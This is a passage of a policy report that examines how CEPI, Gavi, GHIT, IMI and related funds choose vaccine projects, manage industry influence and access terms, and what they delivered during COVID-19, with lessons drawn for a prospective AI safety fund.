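The contracts took longer. *A fast track for vaccine development* (Dumiak, 2019) reported that CEPI announced its first grants in March, April and May 2018. The earliest came almost six months after the board meeting and more than a year after the call opened. CEPI had expected to finish the remaining contracts by the middle of 2018, but by September it had signed contracts for only eight of the 14 vaccines in its portfolio.

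Much of the work in between was due diligence, a detailed check of the applicant and its plans. One team examined the science, costs and patent ownership, and another checked whether the applicant could manage the money. They questioned applicants in writing and visited their sites. The scientific team then rated each project "go", "conditional go" or "no-go" and proposed a revised budget with payments tied to progress. CEPI also had to agree terms on access to the eventual vaccine.

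CEPI ran these checks one after another in the first round. It later ran some of them at the same time, and says this and other lessons shortened the next two rounds. A new research fund could save more time by publishing a standard contract with its call for proposals. CEPI's draft contract was not ready until September 2017, the month the board met.

### How projects continue or stop

A CEPI contract divides a project into work packages. Under the procedure it described in 2019, CEPI commits money for one package at a time and releases it in installments. The developer reports every quarter and applies for the next installment every six months. An internal committee usually approves the request after a short review.

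At the end of a package, the project reaches a stage gate, where it must meet agreed criteria to receive more money. A joint committee of CEPI staff and the developer's representatives and a separate review committee both examine the results. CEPI's chief executive then decides whether to fund the next package. CEPI can also withhold money or end the contract if a developer makes too little progress or breaks its terms.

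CEPI and the developer agree on the criteria in advance, so they do not have to negotiate over what counts as failure when the developer is about to lose its funding. Staff who have worked on a project for years may still apply the criteria leniently because they are reluctant to stop it. CEPI adds outside experts to the joint committee only if it thinks they are needed. An AI safety fund could require them at every stage gate.

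CEPI can stop funding a vaccine candidate even after it passes its stage gate. If several candidates for the same disease succeeded, CEPI planned to compare them in a portfolio review and continue only with the best. It did not intend to choose straight after phase 1, when it would have known little about how well the vaccines worked. CEPI also reviews the whole portfolio every year to see where it needs more candidates.

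Although CEPI's advisers were interested in diversity, 11 of the 14 vaccines in its portfolio in September 2018 used viral vectors, harmless viruses that carry part of the dangerous one. Six of the vaccines were for Lassa, four for MERS and four for Nipah. Some advisers thought the Nipah vaccines relied too heavily on viral vectors and suggested looking for other approaches. A fund that depends on applications can only choose from what researchers send in, so it may have to approach some researchers itself.

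### How many failures to expect

A fund also needs to know how many projects to start so that enough remain at the end. CIDRAP's *New $460 million effort takes aim at MERS, Lassa, Nipah* reported in January 2017 that CEPI wanted two vaccine candidates for each disease, or six in total.

CEPI's estimates of how many vaccine candidates would succeed became more cautious. In its 2016 business plan, it assumed that seven to nine candidates, some already in human trials, would yield four to six that completed phase 2. In 2019 it estimated that it needed three to five preclinical candidates for each success. At that rate, the 14 vaccines in its portfolio would produce three to five successes.

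The reviewers of the first call were more optimistic than the historical record. Multiplying their average scores for the applicant, feasibility and manufacturing gives each project's chance of completing phase 2, which was about 20% for even the weakest proposal. These chances add up to about seven successes among the 14 recommended proposals. The study that reports the scores cites a historical success rate of less than 10%, which would mean one or two.

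These 18 proposals had already passed a first selection, so reviewers could reasonably expect somewhat better odds than the historical average. But they probably overestimated those odds, and averaging several experts' estimates does not correct an error they all share. Discussion may help more. When CEPI later reviewed proposals for vaccine technologies, the reviewers lowered their estimates considerably after meeting in person, which changed how the projects ranked.

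### Preparing for an unknown disease

CEPI's list could not include undiscovered diseases, so in 2017 CEPI opened a second call, for platform technologies. A platform is a standard way of making vaccines that developers can adapt to a new virus by changing the part of the vaccine that the immune system learns to recognise.

The call set three speed targets. A platform should deliver a vaccine ready for human trials within 16 weeks of the developer identifying what to put in it. The vaccine should start protecting people within six weeks of the first dose, and the developer should be able to make 100,000 doses within eight weeks of a decision to go ahead.

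*Prioritizing investments in rapid response vaccine technologies for emerging infections* (Gouglas and Marsh, 2021) describes how CEPI, with about US$140 million, chose among sixteen projects that asked for a total of US$390 million. This time the model accounted for diversity by calculating the chance that at least one project of each type would work. Two projects with a 30% chance each, for example, have a 51% chance of producing at least one success, because the chance that both fail is 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%.

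A survey then measured how much 48 reviewers, staff and advisers valued success with each type of technology. Raising the chance of a working RNA platform from zero to 30% was worth 1.31 points on the survey's scale, but raising it from 30% to 60% added only 0.36. Raising the chance of a working protein platform from zero to 20% was worth 0.71. Once CEPI had a 30% chance of success with RNA, it therefore gained more from starting on proteins than from doubling that chance.

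The model's best portfolio contained two RNA, two viral vector and two protein projects, and the advisers recommended the same six. In simulations that allowed for uncertainty in the estimates, that portfolio beat the runner-up only 54% of the time. After further checks by staff, CEPI's board approved four of the six projects and left out the two riskiest, one viral vector project and one protein project.

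By early 2021, six projects from this call were developing COVID-19 vaccines. The board had approved only four projects, so it had turned down at least two of those six. It had too little money for every good project, so these rejections don't show that it chose badly. But they suggest a fund should stay in touch with promising applicants it rejects, in case it later has more money or an emergency makes their work useful.

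### Why the MERS work helped against COVID-19

The viruses that cause COVID-19 and MERS are both coronaviruses. MERS researchers had already found that antibodies against the spike protein on that virus's surface protected animals, so they had a good idea of what a COVID-19 vaccine should target. Three of CEPI's MERS vaccines were in their first human trials by September 2018. *Immunologic aspects of characteristics, diagnosis, and treatment of coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19)* reports that the vaccines CEPI supported in early 2020 included a DNA vaccine modelled on one for MERS.

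CEPI chose MERS as a threat in its own right and did not predict COVID-19. If the new virus had been unrelated to CEPI's first three diseases, CEPI could have relied only on its platforms. When the advisers assessed the first proposals, they gave a technology's usefulness against new diseases an average weight of only 28%. They rejected Proposal 16, which had the third-highest rating on that criterion. After COVID-19, a higher weight seems justified.

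CEPI has since extended its planning from individual diseases to virus families. Members of a family share many features, so researchers can develop a vaccine against one and use what they learn when a relative appears. They may already know, for example, which protein to target and which doses are safe. About 25 families contain viruses known to infect people. A fund can cover a useful share of these families, but it could never develop a vaccine for every virus that might cause an epidemic.

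### The 100 Days Mission

CEPI now plans much of this work around the 100 Days Mission, which the G7 governments backed in 2021. The aim is to have a vaccine ready for initial authorisation and large-scale manufacture within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. For COVID-19, the first authorisation of a fully tested vaccine, in the United Kingdom, came 326 days after the virus's genetic sequence was published.

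The 100-day target is much more ambitious than the 2017 target for platforms, which allowed 16 weeks (112 days) just to produce a vaccine for its first human trial. Meeting the new target means doing much of the work before an outbreak starts, including developing prototype vaccines for the main virus families, planning trials and making agreements with factories. CEPI can work backwards from the deadline to find the slowest step and pay to shorten it. This gives it a reason to fund a better laboratory test, even though a test by itself would never produce a vaccine.

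A target based on speed also has disadvantages. It may lead a fund to prefer a fast vaccine over a slower one that protects people for longer or is easier to store. CEPI also cannot fully test whether it can meet the target until a new disease appears. Exercises can show how quickly a factory switches to a new product, but they give little evidence of whether a vaccine against an unfamiliar virus will work.

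### Who makes which decision

The table follows CEPI's procedure from 2019 and the current articles of association.

| Decision | Who advises | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| How much money CEPI has | CEPI's staff, through the investment case | Each contributor |
| Which diseases to work on | Scientific Advisory Committee | Board |
| Which projects to fund | Outside reviewers, Scientific Advisory Committee, chief executive | Board, after the Investors Council for commitments above US$100 million |
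| Whether a project gets its next work package | Joint committee, stage gate review committee | Chief executive |

The scientific advisers cannot bind the board, but they have considerable influence. They help to design the call for proposals, choose the shortlist and recommend the winners. The board appears to have followed their advice closely in the first round. The advisers recommended 14 vaccine proposals, split six, four and four among the three diseases, and CEPI's portfolio a year later had 14 vaccines with the same split. The board was more independent on platforms, rejecting two of the advisers' six choices.

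No proposal in the first call would have needed the Investors Council's approval under the present rule, since the most expensive asked for US$68 million. But contributors can also take part in the scientific discussion. Staff from the Gates Foundation and the Wellcome Trust attended the advisers' meeting in September 2018, where the Gates staff presented the foundation's work on antibody treatments as a possible area for CEPI. Both groups had expertise that CEPI needed, but their presence also gave two large contributors an early chance to shape the advice.

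### How Gavi and the Pandemic Fund choose

Gavi chooses new vaccines for its programmes about every five years, through a process called the Vaccine Investment Strategy. Its staff and outside experts narrow down a long list of vaccines and compare those that remain on criteria such as the number of deaths they would prevent and the cost per death prevented. The board then decides which ones to offer countries. Its choices in 2018 included rabies vaccines for people who have been bitten and the broader meningitis vaccines that later became part of Gavi's agreement with the United States.

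Gavi compares all candidate vaccines at once, which makes it harder for a contributor to promote one without anyone asking what else the money could buy. A research fund could also compare problems every few years, but its ranking would be much less reliable than Gavi's because it would have no results from large trials to use in estimating benefits.

The Pandemic Fund compares applications from countries. It reported receiving 179 proposals worth more than US$2.5 billion in its first round, for which it had planned to spend about US$300 million. Its Technical Advisory Panel assessed them, and in July 2023 the board approved 19 grants worth US$338 million. About one application in nine succeeded. In CEPI's first call, by contrast, the advisers recommended 14 of the 18 full proposals.

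With so little money for so many applicants, even a good panel has to reject proposals that differ only slightly from the winners, and most applicants do a great deal of work without getting funded. A short preliminary application can reduce this wasted work, and in CEPI's first call it saved 15 of the 33 applicants from writing a full proposal. But it also adds a round of review, and CEPI used a single step for its third call.

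## How companies pay, advise and receive money

Health funds depend on companies. A university can design a vaccine, but companies own most of the factories, run most of the large trials and apply for the licences. CEPI gives companies grants, Gavi buys their products, and GHIT takes their money and may later fund projects they take part in. Each fund wants their expertise but has to stop them from steering decisions towards their own products.

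The table adds a fourth arrangement, the Innovative Medicines Initiative (IMI), a research partnership between the European Union and the drug industry.

| Fund | Do companies pay in? | Can they receive money? | Board votes for companies | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEPI | None on its 2019 list of investors | Yes, as grants | None reserved | Members declare their interests; contracts set access terms |
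| Gavi | Not in return for their seats | Yes, as suppliers | 2 of 27 | Members step out of decisions that affect them |
| GHIT | Yes | Yes, through joint projects | None | Companies stay out of the board and grant selection |
| IMI | Yes, mostly in staff time and materials | Large companies get no EU money | Half | The public side can refuse any topic |

### Companies at CEPI

CEPI's articles require its board to take account of the views of industry, governments, universities and civil society, but no company has a seat by right. People from industry can still join as independent members, who do not represent investors. In 2019, for example, Rajeev Venkayya was a voting member while running the vaccine business of the Japanese drug company Takeda. He also chaired the CEPI board's committee on nominations and pay.

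CEPI's board members must try to avoid conflicts of interest, declare any interest in a proposed deal and refuse benefits that outsiders offer them because of their position. But the board can authorise a conflict, and the articles leave the details to a separate policy. The board can change that policy by an ordinary majority, whereas a change to the articles also needs the contributors' consent. A new fund could therefore write into its articles that a member with a financial interest must leave the room.

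CEPI can also get advice from outsiders without giving them a vote. Its Joint Coordination Group, for example, discusses how to get finished vaccines to the people who need them. CEPI controls what a company does mainly through the contract. The contract's equitable access terms set conditions on price, supply and rights that oblige the developer to make the vaccine available to people at risk. In 2018 CEPI and one of its early partners fell out over how strict these terms should be.

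### The first access policy and its revision

CEPI's interim board approved its first equitable access policy in February 2017. Legal experts from WHO, the Wellcome Trust and the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) helped write it. The policy set out what CEPI expected from grant recipients on prices and intellectual property. CEPI would also publish a summary of each contract's access provisions, unless the board approved an exception.

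Companies had three main objections, according to ACTION (2024), a partnership of health advocacy groups. They feared losing control of intellectual property that they also wanted to use in other products. They disliked a "step-in" clause that would let CEPI take over a project, transfer it to a competitor or share its data if the company put profit before access. They also thought letting CEPI set a price by itself would be a dangerous precedent.

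Companies had a real reason to worry about intellectual property. A company may use the same technology for a Lassa vaccine, which will never make much money, and for a profitable vaccine against another disease. If CEPI can give that technology to a competitor, the company risks far more than its income from the Lassa vaccine. Some civil society groups and academics replied that CEPI spent mostly public money, so its products should belong to the public and be affordable for poorer countries. They also complained that CEPI had consulted them only after drafting the policy.

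The interim board had asked for a review after a year. In the summer of 2018, MSF commented on the proposed changes and suggested that a committee of independent experts check contracts with commercial developers. Under the draft sent to the board in October, CEPI no longer needed the board's approval to keep a summary secret. MSF's international president, Joanne Liu, opposed the draft at her last meeting as a board member.

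In December the board adopted an even shorter policy of about two pages. It kept the principle that vaccines should go first to the people who need them to end an outbreak, regardless of their ability to pay. It dropped most of the detailed requirements on prices and intellectual property, as well as the promise to publish summaries. CEPI's staff would instead summarise the contracts for the board.

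MSF's *Open letter to CEPI Board Members* (2019) called the new policy "vague, toothless and weak". MSF argued that the policy no longer guaranteed an affordable price and gave contributors no basis for holding CEPI to account. It also objected that staff would write the detailed guidance in secret. In MSF's view, CEPI had given in to industry before properly trying the original rules.

### The vote in December 2018

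MSF also questioned how the board had made the decision. MSF's policy adviser Katy Athersuch said that only seven voting members had been present, according to *Battle over CEPI's access to vaccines policy deepens* (Ravelo, 2019). The absent members included Peter Piot, director of the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, and the Indian scientist Gagandeep Kang, both of whom Athersuch would have expected to speak up for developing countries.

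CEPI's spokesperson acknowledged that three members had missed the meeting, but said everyone had received the policy in writing in November, with a request for comments. The two accounts are compatible if two of the 12 seats were vacant, which is plausible because three members had recently left. Under CEPI's current articles, four votes are enough to pass a decision at a meeting of seven, so a third of a full board could rewrite one of the organisation's founding policies.

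Better attendance might not have changed the result. Kang told Devex that the board had discussed the documents extensively in meetings, by email and by phone, and she defended the short version as a clear commitment to access. Her absence therefore didn't deprive MSF of a vote, although Piot's position is unknown.

The board's membership was a more lasting problem. Liu's departure left it without a civil society representative, and Venkayya's committee was in charge of finding candidates for the vacancies. Athersuch asked whether anyone would let MSF choose the industry representative. CEPI replied that Venkayya worked with four other committee members, including one each from the Gates Foundation and the German government. In May 2022, more than three years after Liu left, CEPI announced that Githinji Gitahi, the head of the African health organisation Amref, would join the board.

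### Whether the first policy kept companies away

The board stood by the revised policy at its March 2019 meeting in Tokyo. *CEPI Board Reaffirms Commitment To Safeguard Access To New Vaccines* (Fletcher, 2019) reports that CEPI said it had moved from a "rules-based approach" to a "principles-based approach". CEPI said the old requirements had been a barrier to many potential partners, and that it would now write suitable access terms into each legally binding contract.

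That month CEPI also promised to publish an account of how its existing contracts would achieve access. Hatchett, in *You can't beat epidemics without equitable access to vaccines*, linked to that account and to a template contract. He listed five commitments that all of the contracts shared:

- access to the vaccine in an outbreak, regardless of ability to pay;
- measures to make sure that someone completes the project;
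- a share of any commercial returns for CEPI;
- open access to data and samples;
- regular checks on whether the developer keeps its promises.

CEPI's claim that the first policy had put companies off is difficult to test, because companies that walked away left no contracts to examine. CEPI had signed contracts for eight vaccines by September 2018, while the first policy was still in force, so the policy did not deter every company. But MSF complained that the board had never made sure that the policy shaped those contracts. If MSF was right, the contracts do not show that companies would have accepted the policy's terms in full.

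CEPI had a reasonable case for flexibility on price and intellectual property, since strict terms are useless if no capable company accepts them. It had a weaker case for dropping its promise to publish summaries. A company may not want other buyers to know what it conceded, but the original policy already let the board make exceptions.

CEPI then restored some internal scrutiny by setting up an Equitable Access Committee of its board to review funding agreements. This was close to what MSF had proposed, and in March 2020 MSF said it was "cautiously optimistic". But according to Public Citizen's *Covax's Choices* (2020), the committee's members had told CEPI that January to be clearer about how it implemented the policy "in a way that has teeth".

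According to ACTION, an outside evaluation in 2022 still found it unclear how CEPI implemented the policy, and CEPI published a framework in 2023 to explain this. The committee also had trouble keeping members. In June 2022 it had only three of its usual five (Ravelo, 2022, *CEPI external review recommends civil society and LMIC representatives*).

### What later contracts secured

The best evidence on the revised policy comes from the *Equitable Access Review of CEPI's Chikungunya Partnership Agreements* (2025) by Georgetown University's O'Neill Institute. CEPI commissioned the review and gave the institute access to four confidential contracts for chikungunya vaccines. Two were with the European company Valneva. The other two were with Themis Bioscience and with a partnership between an Indian manufacturer and the International Vaccine Institute.

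| Subject | What CEPI obtained | Gaps or differences between contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Doses for outbreaks | In some contracts, the right to direct the use of a one-year stock that the manufacturer keeps renewing | Others only require the parties to discuss in good faith how to use the project's results |
| Production by others | A Public Health License to have the vaccine made and sold for an outbreak, under set conditions | One contract appears to let the developer ask a court to stop CEPI from using it |
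| Price | Commitments to prices that poorer countries can afford and manufacturers can sustain | The contracts use different methods |
| Technology transfer | Valneva's second contract moves a production step to the Serum Institute of India | Some contracts have only general wording |
| Clinical results | Submission for publication within 12 months of a study's end | Data-sharing requirements varied |

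CEPI also negotiated a share of sales revenue from rich countries and terms on priority review vouchers. The US government awards these vouchers for products against neglected diseases, and they speed up the review of a later drug. Their owners can also sell them to other companies. A company that earns money from travellers' vaccines or a voucher can therefore help pay for CEPI's next project.

The contracts with these partners restored much of what MSF feared the new policy had lost. The Public Health License serves a similar purpose to the disputed step-in clause, although CEPI can use it only to respond to outbreaks or prepare for them. CEPI has considerable freedom over when to use it, because after consulting experts it can decide for itself that the need to prepare has increased.

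In early 2023, chikungunya cases rose sharply in Paraguay, and CEPI faced the possibility of using its right to Valneva's stock of a vaccine that was not yet licensed. The O'Neill Institute notes that this raised questions about the manufacturer's interests, the Paraguayan government's demand for the doses and the effect on the vaccine's licensing. A contract that reserves doses does not oblige a government to accept them. CEPI is also not a party to its partners' later agreements to sell vaccines to other buyers, so it may have little control over the terms.

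The public must still rely mainly on summaries and commissioned reviews. CEPI told Ravelo that it could not publish the full contracts on its own because they contain its partners' confidential information, although its board and investors could see them on request. MSF's Francisco Viegas criticised terms that oblige a partner only to make its "best efforts", which are hard to enforce. In December 2023, activist groups again asked CEPI to publish the terms of any pricing agreements (Green, 2023, *Vaccine org CEPI under pressure to share pricing agreements*). A new fund could avoid much of this dispute by reserving the right to publish access terms in every contract before it pays anything.

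### Small companies accept stricter terms

In *The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI)*, Halabi, Gostin and colleagues (2023) examined 28 agreements, most of them for COVID-19 vaccines, with 17 partners. They found that CEPI got better access terms from universities and newer, smaller biotechnology companies than from larger, more established companies.

A small company may need CEPI's grant to survive, while a large one can use its own money or sell to a rich government. CEPI says in *Enabling equitable access* that its investments gave COVAX, the international programme for sharing COVID-19 vaccines, first refusal on hundreds of millions of doses. But Public Citizen, a US consumer group, argues that weak conditions allowed companies such as Moderna and AstraZeneca to prioritise sales to rich countries.

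The pattern suggests that rewriting CEPI's policy can have only a limited effect. If CEPI alone demands a low price, a large company can look for a less demanding funder. The company would have fewer alternatives if all public funders asked for similar terms. CEPI urged the negotiators of the WHO pandemic agreement to consider restoring a provision on conditions, such as technology transfer and pricing, for publicly funded research.

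The treaty's wording is less strict than a common standard would be. DNDi (2026), a non-profit drug developer, quotes the passage on access provisions in research funding, under which such provisions "may include" licences for manufacturers in developing countries, affordable pricing and access to technology. Governments can therefore comply in quite different ways, and a company can still compare their offers.

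### Gavi gives its suppliers votes

Vaccine manufacturers in industrialised countries choose one member of Gavi's board, and those in developing countries choose another. Under Gavi's *By-Laws* (2020), the nominating committee must accept a group's choice unless the person does not meet minimum criteria or the group has broken its own selection procedure. If the committee rejects the choice, the group can appeal to the full board. A group can also replace its representative at any time or keep the same person for as long as it likes.

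Gavi therefore has little say over who speaks for its suppliers. This makes sense for a representative seat, because manufacturers would not trust someone picked by their largest customer. The manufacturers in the two seats are not natural allies either, because established companies in rich countries often compete with cheaper producers in India for the same orders.

Manufacturers can tell Gavi's board how long a new factory takes to build, or whether enough of a replacement vaccine will be available. They could give this advice without a vote, but Gavi began as an alliance of everyone involved in vaccination, and a vote gives suppliers some responsibility for a plan they have to carry out.

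Gavi's conflict-of-interest policy requires board members to declare their interests and step out of decisions that affect them. The minutes record who did so. Gavi also has a separate committee for market-sensitive decisions, so that manufacturers do not learn its purchasing plans before they negotiate prices.

A member who withdraws is not counted as voting against. If both industry members withdraw and everyone else votes, a contested proposal needs 17 votes instead of 18. Under CEPI's three-quarters rule for loans and mergers, however, withdrawing has the same effect as voting no.

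A recusal rule works best for narrow decisions. A manufacturer clearly has an interest in a decision to buy its own vaccine, but almost every large decision about Gavi's budget affects manufacturers in some way. If they had to withdraw from all of those, they could vote on little of importance. Gavi therefore has to distinguish direct interests from general ones, and companies may still gain a good deal from decisions they are allowed to vote on.

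### GHIT takes companies' money but keeps them out of selection

Wellcome and the United Nations Development Programme also contribute to GHIT, according to GHTC, a coalition that promotes health research. The pharmaceutical companies that contribute to GHIT develop products with international partners, so they may benefit from the grants they help finance.

Devex reports that GHIT keeps contributing companies off its board, selection committee, advisory panel and management. They sit with the other contributors on a council, which has no part in selecting or managing grants. A GHIT representative told Devex that the companies were "not just donating", because their place on the council committed them to the fund.

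GHIT's rule is stricter than Gavi's because GHIT contributors cannot vote on any application. GHIT therefore does not have to decide case by case whether a company has a conflict. A Gavi supplier withdraws when its own interests are at stake, but it can vote on a competitor's application if the link is not too close.

Companies still have some influence under this rule. Reviewers may know that an applicant helps pay for the fund, and staff may worry about the company's next contribution. If the council also helped choose the board, the companies would have an indirect say in who makes the decisions. A new fund that copied GHIT could let companies comment on its strategy but exclude them from appointments.

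Excluding companies from project selection also does not limit how much money they get back. GHIT requires Japanese and foreign organisations to work together on projects. Japan has a limited number of drug companies with suitable laboratories and compound collections, so the companies that contribute to GHIT are likely to take part in many projects. The government may want this, since one purpose of GHIT is to bring Japanese industry into research on neglected diseases.

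Two measures show how much money contributing companies get back from a fund: the total awarded to projects that include them, and the amount paid to the companies themselves. Suppose a fund awards US$100 million, of which US$60 million goes to projects with a contributing company. The companies receive US$15 million of that US$60 million, and universities and other partners get the rest. The US$60 million overstates what the companies were paid, but the US$15 million may understate their benefit if they end up owning the product. GHIT publishes its awards and the partners in each project, so outsiders can check both measures.

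A fund could also publish success rates. If 40% of applications with a contributing company succeeded and only 20% of the others did, the fund should find out why. The difference would not prove favouritism, because large companies may write better proposals. A panel could rescore a sample of the proposals without the applicants' names, although experts can often identify the applicant from a well-known compound.

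### The Innovative Medicines Initiative makes industry an equal partner

The European Commission and EFPIA, the European drug industry's trade association, started the Innovative Medicines Initiative (IMI) in 2008. Its second phase, from 2014 to 2020, had a budget of about €3.3 billion. The EU was to contribute up to €1.64 billion and the companies €1.43 billion, mostly as staff time, laboratory work and materials. Other partners could add the rest. The EU money went to universities, small firms, patient groups and other participants, but not to large companies.

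The Commission and EFPIA each held half the votes on the governing board, so neither could start a research topic without the other. Companies also had to volunteer people and materials for each topic. They could therefore block a project by voting against it or by offering nothing.

In May 2020 Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that investigates lobbying, published a report arguing that IMI was spending public money on industry's priorities instead of on research the market neglected. The Guardian drew wide attention to the report's finding that the companies had not taken up a 2017 Commission proposal for research on "biopreparedness", which would help to develop and approve vaccines against dangerous pathogens before an outbreak.

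IMI replied that the proposed research was small in scope. It would have improved animal and computer models, so that regulators could rely on them more when assessing vaccines that could not go through a normal trial. IMI also pointed out that infectious diseases had long been among its priorities. Its ZAPI project, which began in 2015 with about €20 million, covered viruses that spread from animals to people, including the MERS coronavirus. IMI had also put more than €200 million into Ebola research.

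The reply is convincing on the most dramatic charge, because better models might have helped regulators but would not have produced a COVID-19 vaccine by 2020. It is less convincing on how IMI chose its topics. The Commission thought the work was worth doing but could not do it through IMI unless the companies agreed.

The companies' hesitation was understandable, because they would have had to put their own staff on research with little commercial return. The same market failure led to the creation of CEPI. A partnership that needs a company to volunteer for every topic will tend to neglect such research, even if nobody acts in bad faith. The Commission could still pay for it from its other research programmes. A new partnership could also put part of the public money in a separate budget that only the public side controls.

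### Paying companies for results

Grants are push funding, because they pay for research as it is done. With pull funding, a funder promises to pay once a result or product exists. No committee has to choose between companies at the start, because any company that meets the conditions can collect the payment.

The best-known example is the advance market commitment for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. In 2009 six contributors signed agreements worth US$1.5 billion. Italy gave US$635 million, the United Kingdom US$485 million, Canada US$200 million, Russia US$80 million, and Norway and the Gates Foundation US$50 million each. Gavi ran the programme with the World Bank and UNICEF.

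The aim was a supply of 200 million doses a year. A company that agreed to supply part of this for ten years earned the same share of the subsidy:

Company's subsidy = US$1.5 billion × (doses promised per year ÷ 200 million)

The company also had to sell every dose to Gavi for no more than US$3.50. The subsidy paid it another US$3.50 on each of the first doses, until its share ran out. A company that promised 30 million doses a year, for example, earned 15% of the subsidy, or US$225 million, which covered the extra US$3.50 on about 64 million of the 300 million doses it sold over ten years. Its average price was therefore at most US$4.25 a dose.

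The early bonus helped companies recover the cost of new factories, and the price cap stopped them from raising prices once countries depended on the vaccine. The US$1.5 billion did not cover the basic price. Gavi and the recipient countries still had to pay that, and it would come to as much as US$7 billion for the full two billion doses.

GSK and Pfizer signed the first contracts in 2010, each for 30 million doses a year, and later promised more. The Serum Institute of India joined in 2020, offering a vaccine at about US$2 a dose. The economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder reviewed the programme that year and reported that more than 150 million children had been vaccinated, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. At three doses per child, that is around 450 million doses.

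Kremer and his colleagues regard the vaccination programme as highly cost-effective, at less than US$100 per year of healthy life gained. They also found that the vaccine spread through poor countries faster than the rotavirus vaccine, which was introduced at about the same time without such a commitment. The comparison is useful but not conclusive, because the vaccines also differed in other ways, such as supply problems and the order in which countries wanted to introduce them.

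Critics such as MSF and the sociologist Donald Light objected that most of the subsidy would go to GSK and Pfizer, whose vaccines already had a profitable market in rich countries. Both vaccines were licensed or close to it when the contracts became available, so the commitment did little to get them invented. It mainly paid for more production and earlier supply to poor countries, and outsiders knew too little about manufacturing costs to judge how much subsidy this required.

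Both sides can be right, because a vaccine that saves a child's life for a modest sum is a good purchase even if the manufacturer would have accepted less. Showing that the subsidy itself was good value would require knowing how many doses the companies would have supplied for a smaller subsidy. The Serum Institute's vaccine is perhaps the better example of encouraging development, but grants through the non-profit PATH also helped pay for it.

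Pull funding also requires contributors to describe the result in advance. For pneumococcus, they could specify which strains a vaccine had to cover, and an independent committee could check whether it qualified. This is much harder in early research, where nobody knows what a good solution looks like. A small laboratory may also be unable to wait several years for payment.

### What can be separated

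GHIT's companies have paid into a research fund for more than a decade without any vote on its grants, which is good evidence that a fund can accept a company's money without letting it choose projects. A fund can also take companies' advice without giving them votes, as CEPI can by consulting industry through advisory groups. The pneumococcal commitment paid companies by a published formula, which left them little to lobby for once the rules were fixed.

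CEPI's dispute over access shows the limits of such rules. Companies had no reserved seat on CEPI's board and, judging by its list of investors, had paid nothing into it. They still helped bring about a new policy because CEPI needed their technology and factories. At IMI, companies held half the votes, but they also had influence because a topic could hardly go ahead if no company offered its staff.

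A fund can therefore decide who votes on grants, but its rules cannot remove a company's power to refuse to cooperate. It can weaken that power by working with several competing companies, agreeing common terms with other funders and keeping some money for research that needs no company's consent. Publishing the terms would also let outsiders see what each company demanded. These precautions matter most where only a few companies have what the fund needs, as could happen if AI safety researchers needed access to the most capable models.

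## What the funds have delivered

CEPI says it has supported more than 50 vaccine candidates and made 25 investments in platform technologies. These figures show what CEPI funded, but not how much difference its funding made. Without CEPI, another funder might have paid for the same vaccine, or the company might have gone ahead alone, perhaps a year later. Evaluators call this the problem of attribution. It is hardest where CEPI was one of many funders, as with COVID-19, and easier where it was almost the only one.

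### The first COVID-19 decisions

CEPI announced its first three COVID-19 projects on 23 January 2020, twelve days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence and a week before WHO declared an international emergency. The partners were the US company Inovio, the University of Queensland in Australia and Moderna, which was developing its vaccine with the US National Institutes of Health. CEPI's first call for proposals had taken more than a year to produce a contract. CEPI moved faster this time partly because it had already examined Inovio and Queensland and agreed terms with them for other work.

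Of the three projects, only Moderna's led to a licensed vaccine. Queensland abandoned its vaccine in December 2020 because it could make people test falsely positive for HIV, and Inovio never obtained a licence. CEPI had given Moderna only about US$1 million, to make doses for the first human trial. The US government later committed nearly US$1 billion to Moderna's development work and another US$1.5 billion to buy the first 100 million doses.

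Within two weeks, CEPI had funded a vaccine that later succeeded, but its US$1 million may not have made the vaccine available any sooner. The National Institutes of Health was already working with Moderna and could probably have found the money itself.

### Seven licensed vaccines

CEPI backed about a dozen COVID-19 vaccines in the first wave, and seven of the vaccines it supported had obtained a licence by the end of 2023. The best independent account of this work is a mid-term review by the consultancies Itad and Market Access Africa, which CEPI (2025) published with its own response. In that response, CEPI reports that it has invested US$2.25 billion in programmes since 2017, including US$1.4 billion for COVID-19.

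The reviewers found that CEPI had spent little on the vaccines that mattered most and a great deal on two that came late.

| Vaccine | CEPI's money | US government money promised in 2020, including for doses | When it became useful to poorer countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford/AstraZeneca | Small and limited in scope, according to the reviewers | Up to US$1.2 billion | 2021, as the most widely used CEPI-backed vaccine while supply was short |
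| Moderna | About US$1 million | About US$2.5 billion | 2022, when supply was no longer the problem |
| Novavax | Almost US$400 million | US$1.6 billion | From 2022 |
| Clover | Almost US$400 million | None known | From 2022 |

A funder's share of the money is only a rough guide to its share of the credit, because early funding can matter more than later funding. CEPI committed most of its funding for Novavax in May 2020, two months before the US government announced its US$1.6 billion. Novavax was a small company that had never brought a vaccine to market, and CEPI's support may have helped it look like a serious candidate. CEPI has a better claim to have been decisive for Clover, a Chinese company, but Clover's vaccine arrived too late to help much with the shortage.

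The Oxford vaccine is harder to classify. In June 2020 CEPI and Gavi signed a US$750 million agreement with AstraZeneca to manufacture, buy and distribute 300 million doses. The money went mainly towards supply, and the British and American governments and Oxford's own earlier research did more to create the vaccine.

The first fully tested COVID-19 vaccine to be authorised, from Pfizer and BioNTech, had no CEPI funding, so the world would have had a vaccine in December 2020 even if CEPI had never existed. Halabi and colleagues note that the US government alone took stakes in six candidates and by March 2021 had bought more than a billion doses, all for its own population. CEPI could not match that spending. Its contribution must lie mostly in additional vaccines and in getting doses to countries that could not make such deals.

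In *CEPI Publishes Independent Outcome Evaluation of CEPI 1.0*, CEPI's chief executive, Hatchett (2022), called its work "a significant contribution" to the fight against the pandemic. Most people interviewed for the mid-term review would agree. One of the results CEPI set itself was the end of the pandemic's acute phase, and the reviewers counted this as accomplished. That phase would have ended eventually even without CEPI, and a fund should judge itself on results that could have been different if it had done its work badly.

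### COVAX

COVAX was an attempt to buy COVID-19 vaccines for the whole world through one programme. CEPI, Gavi and WHO set it up in 2020 and ran it with UNICEF. CEPI paid for research and reserved factory capacity, Gavi bought the doses, WHO worked out how to allocate them, and UNICEF handled most deliveries. Richer countries could buy vaccines through COVAX with their own money, while contributors paid for vaccines for 92 poorer countries through a separate fund, the COVAX Advance Market Commitment.

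COVAX aimed to deliver two billion COVID-19 vaccine doses by the end of 2021, enough to protect health workers and the people most at risk everywhere, but it delivered only about half that number.

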